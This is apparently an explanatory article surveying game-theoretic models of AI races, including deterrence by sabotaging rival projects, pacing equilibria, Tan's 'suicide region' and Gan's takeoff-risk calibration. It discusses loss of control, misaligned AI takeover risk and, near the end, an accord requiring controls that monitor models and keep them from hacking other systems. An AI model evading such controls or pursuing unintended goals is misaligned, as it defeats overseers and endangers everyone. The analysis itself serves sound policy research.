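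Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in this model however high *c* is, because both countries incur all of *c* as soon as one accelerates. A second racer adds no danger, so a country loses nothing by accelerating if its rival already has. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, only the winner can cause a catastrophe, and a state that pauses while its rival races may still win and prevent one. A high enough *C* therefore makes both states pause even if they don't trust each other.

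The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on how much danger the second racer adds. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that if the loser's system can also cause a catastrophe, restraint can be the best choice even when the other state builds. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues instead that the risk of a shared catastrophe does not deter states at all once a race is under way.

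Abraham and colleagues also let the countries invest in repeated rounds until AGI arrives. In the simplest version, each country keeps the same strategy throughout and earns something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Suppose the gain from accelerating exceeds *c* by 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint can last if a careful country earns at least 0.11 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it must earn at least 1 more. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when AGI is further away, but only if a careful country earns more in the meantime, and a country that accelerates may well have better products to sell. The requirement is weaker if countries punish a breach by accelerating forever. Restraint can then last if AGI is far enough away and the countries earn more when both are careful than when both accelerate.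 *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe conditions for cooperation between companies, and these also apply to states. A smaller gap between *A* and *B* reduces both what a state gains by exploiting its rival's restraint and what it loses if its rival does the same. A larger *c* increases the shared loss from racing, which makes joint restraint more beneficial. Trust, the remaining condition, helps only once the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

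### Sabotage as a third strategy

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that comes close. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of possible measures, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might lead states to police themselves. Deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it.

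In the example above, with *C* = 2, suppose the frontrunner discovers and destroys a racing laggard's project with probability *r*, which leaves the laggard with 0. Racing is then worth (1 − *r*) × 0.34 to the laggard, and it prefers to pause once *r* exceeds 21 percent. The threat can thus work even if detection is far from perfect, but false alarms weaken it. If the frontrunner also attacks a pausing laggard 10 percent of the time, *r* must exceed 29 percent, and if it attacks regardless of what the laggard does, the laggard has no reason to pause.

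The threat must also be credible. If the frontrunner doesn't attack, its best option is to race as well, for a payoff of 0.32. If an attack would either secure it a safe win or start a war as bad as losing control of superintelligence, attacking is better than racing only when the chance of war is below about 23 percent.

Critics doubt that states could meet these conditions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption: there must be a level of progress that others can observe and interrupt, and interrupting it must prevent more capable systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that better algorithms and chips do not depend on large data centres. As these improvements accumulate, developers will need less computing power in one place, so sabotage can delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it permanently.

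Deterrence also requires rival governments to believe that others would act. Critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether powerful states have the foresight to consider such aggressive measures. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that security establishments will understand the stakes, because even a state's allies would have reason to fear a project that might escape control.

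The most serious objection to sabotage is that it could escalate. As developers improve their defences, cyberattacks and covert sabotage may stop working, which would leave only missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that fires on a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system there, and so risks a nuclear war. They concede that an unrestrained race also makes war more likely, and do not know which danger is greater. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy would not solve the problem. If spies can penetrate a project, the rival can keep up by stealing its results, and if they cannot, the rival has more reason to attack.

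### How decisive is the advantage?

Both the temptation to race and the case for sabotage depend on how much the winner gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a state would gain much just by being first. If power depends on the size of the lead, a state whose AI is slightly better than its rival's may gain little, even if it could easily defeat a state that had only today's systems. Large leads are also hard to keep, because rivals can steal a model or train their own on its outputs. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and factories grow more slowly than software improves.

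The main reply is that AI systems may soon speed up AI research, so that a small lead quickly becomes a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress also makes loss of control more likely, and a state that loses control of its AI has no advantage.

They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 to reflect doubts about a decisive advantage. These changes alone do not remove the incentive to race, because racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, and racing is still better than holding back against a rival that races. The game becomes a trust problem only when they also raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and enforceable rules. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much cooperation would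 achieve. But they subtract the dangers only from mutual racing, although many of those dangers also threaten a state that races alone. Subtracting them there too would strengthen the argument.

Doubts about a decisive advantage also weaken part of Katzke and Futerman's argument, since a less powerful system would threaten its makers and other states less. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause becomes easier as the ratio (1 + *C*)/*W* rises. The ratio still rises if *W* and *C* both fall by half.

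### Talking a race into existence

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh drew attention to the rhetoric and risks of an AI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that such rhetoric can be self-fulfilling, because a state that declares that it intends to win gives its rival reason to think restraint is hopeless. That belief can change the rival's decision in a trust problem, though it would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma. In the example above, the laggard abandons the pause as soon as its confidence in the frontrunner drops below 86 percent.

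Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that states were not yet racing to AGI. This answers the objection that a state cannot end a race by changing its rhetoric if its rival has already begun racing. They pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that Ó hÉigeartaigh had found no good evidence in China's public statements or investments that it was racing to AGI. Sceptics of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025 with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. A company's plan does not establish what its government intends, but such news can make a rival state less willing to pause.

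## Races over time under a shared catastrophe

A developer that can watch its rivals can slow down, see whether they follow, and speed up again if they don't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that this can make two profit-maximising firms hold back, provided that the danger is large enough. Tan argues, by contrast, that once a race is under way, the size of a shared catastrophe makes no difference to the decision to deploy. The catastrophe harms everyone in both models, so that feature cannot explain the disagreement.

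### A frontier that runs ahead of safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and each firm's capability grows at its chosen speed. Safety, which includes both alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk of catastrophe while the capability frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate that may rise with the gap between the two. Pausing does not remove this hazard until safety catches up. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits permanently.

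If the firms have capabilities *A*₁ and *A*₂, firm 1 earns exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂) per unit of time. Its profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Both firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Take α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, and suppose that the hazard λ is the same at any distance above safety. (The unit of time is arbitrary. If *r* stands for 10 percent a year, one unit is 30 years, and a hazard of 0.3 is 1 percent a year.) The firms start level, exactly at the safety threshold. If both pace, meaning that they advance at speed *g*, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) = 0.5 without any risk. For each unit of initial profit flow, this is worth

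1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.40.

If both race, profits grow at rate α − β = 1, but the hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate, so racing is worth

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ).

The same method gives the value of racing against a rival that keeps pacing, and of pacing against a rival that races:

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race while rival paces | Pace while rival races |
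|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.270 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

If each firm had to commit to one of these speeds forever, the hazard would determine which game they were playing. At a hazard of 0.3, racing is a dominant strategy, and both firms prefer joint racing to joint pacing. At 0.7, racing is still dominant, but both firms would be better off if both paced, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 1.2, each firm does best by copying the other, so they face a trust problem.

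### Racing, pacing or either

Fudenberg and Koh let the firms change speed at any time, and each firm sees the other's capability immediately. They look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which a firm's plan depends only on the current capabilities and the state of safety, and is the best plan from every possible position, including those the firms never reach.

The result depends on two cutoffs. Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed. If both firms do this, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. If only one does, its profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)α, which is 1. Fudenberg and Koh compare the hazard with these two numbers. (If the hazard varies with distance, they use the constant hazard that would make joint racing equally valuable.)

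At a hazard of 0.3, below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races from the safety threshold sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same hazard whatever its rival does. Its profits are lowest when the rival also races. Racing therefore guarantees each firm a payoff of at least 0.435, which is more than the 0.40 it would get from pacing forever.

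When the hazard is 0.7, between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level at the threshold advance together as safety does, and a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. A firm that breaks away gets 0.370, less than it would have got by pacing. It doesn't get the 0.455 in the table because its rival starts racing before the lead is worth anything. In the racing equilibrium, each firm expects the other to race whatever happens. A leader that slows down gives up 1 in profit growth to avoid a hazard of only 0.7, while its rival uses the time to catch up. The loss from slowing down can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the hazard rises with distance, a leader that lets its racing rival catch up gets 0.340 instead of 0.345.

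At a hazard of 1.2, above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing from every position is not. A leader at the safety threshold with a rival racing behind it avoids a hazard of 1.2 if it paces until the rival draws level, and gives up only 1 in profit growth. It will therefore slow down, even if it expects the race to resume afterwards. This does not rule out every equilibrium that involves some racing.

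The ability to respond thus makes restraint possible in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. The firms could also use a grim trigger, pacing until one of them races and then racing forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this strategy can sustain permanent pacing exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. The threat is a weaker deterrent if a firm can secretly build a lead before it deploys its models.

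Faster progress in safety helps pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.3, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.7. Patience also helps, but only if the hazard grows as the frontier moves further ahead of safety, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers late in a race. Less obviously, stronger rivalry makes pacing possible at lower hazards. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the second unchanged. When each firm's progress mostly takes profit from the other, the two gain little by racing together and have more reason to stop.

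### Limits of self-interested restraint

Firms in this model pace to protect their profits, but the most profitable choice can still be very dangerous. At a hazard of 0.3, the firms race even though a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, because they discount the future and count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

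Whether firms pause also depends on where they start. If the frontier is already above the safety threshold, a pause gives up growth, and the hazard continues until safety catches up. In the example with a hazard of 0.7, two firms that are level will pause only if the wait is at most 0.07 units of time, or about two years if *r* stands for 10 percent a year. At a hazard of 1.2, they will wait up to about five and a half years. If safety is further behind than that, they race, even under the plan that would have kept them pacing from a safe start. A firm with a lead may also race a little further before it pauses.

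More elaborate strategies do not always make the outcome safer. When firms are patient enough, some equilibria give both of them more than pacing does because the firms take turns at risky development, so the best outcome for the firms is not the safest one. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily, joint racing from the safety threshold is the only outcome, whatever threats they use. In the example, this would require *r* + λ to exceed 5, but the sum is only 3.3 at a hazard of 0.3. Permanent pacing is still impossible at that hazard, but the result does not rule out partial restraint.

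### A stop that cannot be undone

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, gives firms a simpler choice. Both advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes from pushing the frontier into unknown territory, so it disappears once both have stopped. They still earn profits from what they have built. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

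Under these conditions, the frontier cannot pass a certain ceiling. If two firms are level and each believes the other is about to stop, each overestimates the profits from continuing, because its rival is still advancing. The ceiling is the point at which even these firms would stop, because the proportional gain in profit from a little more technology no longer exceeds the hazard.

Suppose both firms reach the ceiling and one stops. The other is now in the situation the optimistic firm imagined, where its rival will not advance further. Advancing further would still add less to its profits than the risk would take away, so it stops too. The first firm can foresee this, so it knows it will not be left behind. With more than two firms, the argument works backwards from the last one still active. That firm would stop, so the second-to-last can safely stop, and so on.

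The frontier also has a lower bound, which is how far a firm would take it if its rival had never left the starting point. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's incentive to advance and may strengthen it, so the last active firm has at least as much reason to continue as it would if its rival had never advanced.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with technology. When they are level, a step forward raises a firm's profit at rate 0.8, with 0.3 from a larger prize and 0.5 from a larger share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at rate 0.4, so it reaches 0.8 at the ceiling, after about 3.5 units of time. The floor is at about 1.9 units, when the chance that a catastrophe has already happened is 44 percent. Perfect monitoring ends the race, but in the equilibrium computed for these values,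 both firms stop only at the ceiling, when that chance is 78 percent.

Permanent stops also rule out some restraint that would benefit both firms. With α = 2, β = 1 and *r* = 3 again, a constant hazard of 1.5 and no progress in safety, stopping together is worth 1/3 (0.333) to each firm, and racing together is worth 1/3.5 (0.286). But if one firm stops for good, the other gains 2 in profit growth by continuing and adds a hazard of only 1.5, so both keep racing. If firms could restart, a firm that stopped could threaten to race again, which could deter the other from continuing. In the model with variable speeds, the cutoffs approach 1 and 2 as *g* approaches zero, so a hazard of 1.5 falls in the range where pacing is possible.

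The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when development stops. If the technology remains dangerous afterward, firms weigh the gain from advancing against the increase in the hazard, not its level, so a severe but constant hazard gives them no reason to stop. A higher background risk can prolong the race, because firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect.

### Waiting to learn

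Safety improves at the same rate in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* whether or not the firms pace. But developers may also learn how to handle a technology by delaying its use. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study the choice between waiting and deploying in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Two states acquire knowledge in three steps, at a speed that depends on chance. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The better it understands a version, the lower the chance of catastrophe, and at the highest level of knowledge no danger remains. A catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, the enmity between them, which is less than 1.

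Consider two states that are level and one step short of full knowledge. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning later without any danger, so each expects to lose *e*/2. Now suppose one deploys the weaker version. With probability *w* this settles the race, and *w* includes a probability *d* of catastrophe. The state avoids its expected loss of *e*/2 whenever the race ends, but pays 1 if it ends in catastrophe. Deployment is therefore better than waiting if *we*/2 > *d*, that is, if

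*e* > 2*d*/*w*.

With *d* = 0.05 and *w* = 0.5, the states wait for full knowledge only if their enmity is at most 0.2. The only drawback to waiting in this model is the chance that the rival will win, so even mild hostility can make them deploy too early.

Safety research can backfire in these races. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, one state is a step ahead of the other and enmity is 0.3. When deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20 percent per attempt, both states wait in the safest equilibrium as long as the gap remains. When the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy that version at once. A modest reduction in risk, such as from 21 to 16 percent, therefore makes a catastrophe more likely overall. Reducing the risk much further makes the race safer, because the states are already deploying that version.

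The laggard's position also matters more here than in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm behind the frontier adds no danger by racing. A hostile laggard will risk using its weaker technology if that technology has a fair chance of success. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the total risk falls. A less hostile or less capable laggard holds back until it has caught up, so in that case a close race is more dangerous than one with a wide gap.

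### When the shared loss cancels

Tan's players are two states that decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π, which rises with time spent on safety research, the system is safe and its owner wins a prize *V*. Otherwise both states suffer a loss *D*. If the runner-up gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

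The expected loss (1 − π)*D* appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, regardless of the size of the catastrophe.

Suppose *I* = 1, π = 0.8, *D* = 20 and *V* = 5. The leader expects −1 and the follower −4, so each state would rather lead, even at a loss. A state would lead for any prize above 1.25, but it expects to gain from deployment only if the prize is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region. If *D* rises to 100, the lower threshold stays at 1.25 and the upper one rises to 26.25. A worse catastrophe therefore does not deter deployment and only widens the range in which deployment is irrational for the group. Counting both states' losses, deployment is worthwhile only for a prize above 11.25 when *D* = 20 and above 51.25 when *D* = 100.

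Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace and loses nothing. Only an attacker risks the loss from a failed strike. With the same numbers, a first strike would need a prize of 6.25, and a more destructive war would raise that figure.

The severity of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the minimum prize that makes a state want to lead rises from 1.25 to 2.5, because a less reliable system is also less likely to deliver the prize. The cancellation also requires that the states be equally likely to cause the catastrophe. If a state believes that its own system is safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, leading reduces its expected loss by 0.1 × 20 = 2. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would rather deploy than follow even if the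 prize were worthless, and a larger *D* strengthens that preference. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have justified developing AI partly by the risk of leaving it to others.

### The missing option

Tan compares leading with following, and in both cases somebody deploys. If neither state deploys, each gets 0, which is better than either −1 or −4. Suppose that both decide at the same moment, and that if both deploy, each is equally likely to be first:

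| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| A deploys | −1, −4 | −2.5, −2.5 |

This is a trust problem, in which a state should wait if it is more than 60 percent sure that its rival will wait. If *D* is 100, the threshold falls to 8 percent, so a worse catastrophe does encourage restraint as long as both states can hold back. Tan leaves out this possibility on the grounds that the race is already under way, so the rival will accelerate even if the state holds back.

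The same reasoning appears in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A firm that is level with a rival that always races cannot make itself safer by slowing down, because the rival sets the frontier. In the example, racing is worth 1/(2 + λ) to this firm and pacing is worth 1/(3 + λ), so racing is better at any hazard λ. Even at a hazard of 12, racing is worth 0.071 and pacing 0.067. The two models therefore imply the same response to a rival that will race regardless, but they differ on whether such a rival is believable.

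Fudenberg and Koh's answer depends on the leading firm, which alone decides whether the frontier is above safety and slows down for its own sake if the hazard is high enough. In Tan's model no state has that control, since either can deploy at any time and cause the same catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also gain a lead gradually and can respond to each other at every moment, whereas Tan's race ends with the first deployment, so no response is possible.

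A visible and permanent stop would matter in Tan's model too. In the suicide region, a state without a rival expects a loss from deploying, so it would rather wait for a safer system. If one state could prove that it had stopped for good, the other would immediately lose its reason to deploy. Tan accepts a similar point, that a leader will weigh the danger in the ordinary way if it knows its rival is far from being able to deploy. But if monitoring shows that one state is about to succeed, Tan expects the other to rush to deploy an unsafe system at the last minute. Tan therefore prefers to change the payoffs through liability and shared prizes. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes closing the suicide region with an intermediary that arranges cooperation between laboratories for a fee.

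### Evidence that would separate the models

Tan points out that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of catastrophe. This acceleration fits the cancellation result, but it fits Fudenberg and Koh's model equally well if developers thought the hazard was low or each expected the other to race. Public support for slowing down is just as ambiguous, because states in Tan's suicide region would also prefer that nobody deployed. In remarks quoted in *Racing to Ruin*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would favour a pause if every rival joined it. Dario Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

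Developers' responses to a rival visibly slowing down would be more informative. If they slow down too, without a government making them, they are behaving like Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms. If they use the opportunity to pull ahead, they may believe the danger is small, or they may be in a race like Tan's. Their estimates of the danger would help distinguish these two explanations, because a developer that believes the hazard is very high and still races when it has a clear lead contradicts Fudenberg and Koh's account.

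A serious but limited accident would be another test. Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that firms have more reason to hold back once they believe the hazard is higher. Tan predicts that such a "warning shot" will not slow the race unless it leads to new rules that change the payoffs. The test would be clean only if the accident changed opinions about how bad a catastrophe would be but not how likely it is, because a lower chance of success also makes Tan's states more reluctant.

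Several companies now sell competing models, so coming second is still valuable, and a lead usually leaves rivals time to respond. These conditions are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions than to Tan's, which concern a future system that would give its first owner lasting dominance. In Tan's formula, letting the runner-up keep 40 percent of the prize raises the value at which states rush to deploy from 1.25 to 6.25. If automated AI research began to turn leads of a few weeks into leads that rivals could not close, we would have more reason to take Tan's model seriously, even if firms had paced successfully until then.

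## What competition adds to speed and risk

AI developers would have some reason to hurry even without rivals, because profits are worth more the sooner they come. A modeller can find how much speed rivalry adds by comparing the speeds companies choose for themselves with their speed when a single rule sets the same one for all. Gan (2026) makes this comparison for three labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

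In the main example, racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the shared rule that is best for the labs, they take 69 months and the chance is 5.8 percent. Gan took the two racing figures from a published scenario and used them as inputs, so only the other two figures are results of the model.

### From computing power to danger

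Gan calls this stretch the takeoff period. It begins with a model that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Throughout the period, each lab divides its computing power in fixed shares among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent.

Progress is proportional to the square root of the computing power spent on capability research. Better models also speed up the research, tenfold by the end, so the second half of the capability gain takes only the last 3 of the 18 months. A lab's total computing power doubles every six months whatever it does. If *x* is the percentage that goes to capability research, the takeoff period lasts *T* months, where

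2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*).

Halving the share of computing power a lab uses for capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens the period only from 18 to 22.1 months. To stretch it to 69 months, the lab must cut that share to 0.06 percent. Its computing power would grow nearly 3,000-fold by the end, so even 0.06 percent would then exceed its entire computing power at the start. A 69-month period therefore requires chips to keep multiplying for almost six years while labs hardly use them for capability research.

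Using a model of a given capability adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each step up in capability. Safety research reduces both risks. A year of it at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard rate at every later capability level to 36 percent of what it would have been.

Delay gives labs more time to learn before each step, but it also exposes them to danger for longer at each level. Gan measures the net effect by the "value of a month", which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard *H*. (The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.) When labs spend half their computing power on capability research, another month lowers *H* by 0.083. At the pace of the common rule, it lowers *H* by only 0.0025, because the labs have already removed most of the danger that delay can remove.

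### Two reasons to hurry

Each lab has its own business, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and every lab's business. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08. With three labs, one that is a year ahead of the other two has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three were level.

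When all the labs follow a common rule, a faster pace doesn't change who wins. It only brings their profits earlier, which is worth 0.25 percent a month, so they keep slowing down until another month of delay would lower the hazard by less than that.

A racing lab has two further reasons to hurry. The first is the contest, since a month's lead improves its chance of the prize and so raises its expected payoff by another 2.5 percent. The second is that a catastrophe would cost all three labs their value, but each lab counts only its own loss, a third of the total. Gan calls this the hazard externality. A racing lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if it lowers the hazard by 3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25 percent. For *N* labs with discount rate *r*, contest sensitivity κ and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, this hurdle is

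*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan also calculates what the labs would do if only one of the two forces were at work:

| Forces at work | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share, percent | Takeoff, months | Catastrophe, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both (racing) | 8.25 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| contest only | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| externality only | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

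The share of the danger due to the contest depends on whether one removes the contest or the externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. Neither order is more correct, because the two forces multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm needs three times as large a safety gain to give up any advantage of speed, including its advantage in the contest.

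Gan also chose the strength of the contest rather than measuring it, setting it at the value that makes racing labs put 50 percent into research. Discounting and the externality account for only 0.75 of the 8.25 percent, so the contest must account for the rest. If the contest were half as sensitive to a head start, labs would put 8 percent into research and the risk would be 49 percent. If it were twice as sensitive, they would put everything except the 5 percent for safety into research, and the risk would be 81 percent.

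The common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out their customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. It is also probably far stricter than most governments would accept. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best the labs can do is a 47 percent risk.

### Where the numbers come from

The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and has proposed rules for slowing it down. It is a judgement about one scenario, and Gan does not present it as an estimate. The same example supplies the 18 months, the number of companies and a 40 percent risk under a regime in which outside assessors judge the danger and the government caps it. Gan uses the 40 percent figure to work out how fast safety research reduces the hazard, adding the assumption that a 12-month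 pause would lower the risk as much as the regime would.

Gan also fits the model to a 25 percent risk at full speed, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, so rivalry adds 21 percentage points instead of 69. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of this gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second. The contest's average share is 44 percent, so the externality now matters slightly more.

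The calibration fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. A month of delay is then worth so little that labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest, and no value of κ can lower that share to 50 percent. In surveys, the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Gan points out that those answers do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figure should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

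The calibration also fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so a lab escapes more of it by hurrying. With a 9-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spend 50 percent on research does best either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can. This case is plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the takeoff period range from 9 to 18 months. Rivalry still matters in such short takeoffs. If κ stays at its original value, the labs go as fast as they can, and removing the contest still closes 91 percent of the gap.

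### The number of competitors

With two labs instead of three, research falls from 50 to 11 percent and the risk from 75 to 53 percent. With four, the labs race at the maximum and the risk is 81 percent. A single lab would choose the pace set by the common rule, because it would have no rivals and would bear the industry's whole loss.

Competition for the prize is strongest with three labs. By Gan's formula, a month's lead improves a lab's chance of winning by an amount worth 2.25 percent of its payoff with two labs, 2.5 percent with three and 2.4 percent with four. A fourth lab still adds to the danger because each lab then takes only a quarter of the industry's loss into account. This calculation assumes that the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If every new lab brings its own hazard instead, each may slow down a little when a fourth joins, but the total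 risk still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs.

Labs in Gan's model keep their computing power when others enter. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide a fixed pool, but splitting the industry into more firms still moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms in this model, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would harm every firm whether or not it raced, so each would rather have a chance of winning, much as in Tan's suicide region.

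Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because the firms spend part of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make the race more dangerous when there are few firms. Dziuda, one of the economists, suggests in the University of Chicago article that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

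In most of the one-shot models, a race is also safer with two competitors than with five, though Polborn's earlier solo model, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, can give the opposite result.

The models differ on what happens if one lab slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to caution leads rivals to slow down as well. In Gan's model, the rivals' chances of winning the prize improve. This gives them more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But as long as their chances are below one half, each month of head start also adds more to those chances, which is a reason to speed up. For a small act of restraint, the reason to slow down is stronger if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times one lab's ordinary business, where *N* is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs, but with three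 the prize must be worth more than 3 times as much as that business, and with four more than 8 times.

In the main example the prize is exactly 3 times as large, so rivals do not react to a small slowdown, but they do react to a large one. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent. This drop is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

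### Sharing every finding

Gan finds one other arrangement that would slow the labs as much as the common rule. Every lab would publish all its capability findings immediately, so that all of them worked from the same frontier. No lab could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The externality would disappear too, because each lab would weigh harm and benefit in the same proportion as the industry as a whole. With three labs, a lab's research would have only a third of its effect on the common frontier, so the lab would gain only a third as much time from it. The lab would still count only its own third of the harm.

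This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that races can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In their model, teams learn who is ahead but not how to catch up.

Gan describes three ways real releases fall short of this ideal. If a lab publishes with a delay, it keeps a head start for that long. If it holds some research back, it again has a private reason to hurry. Foreign rivals can also read the findings, an effect the model leaves out. The model counts only the danger that a lab's own AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, so it leaves out the danger that people might misuse what the labs publish. The result also doesn't explain why a lab would start publishing, since the first to do so gives away its lead.

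### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
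- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

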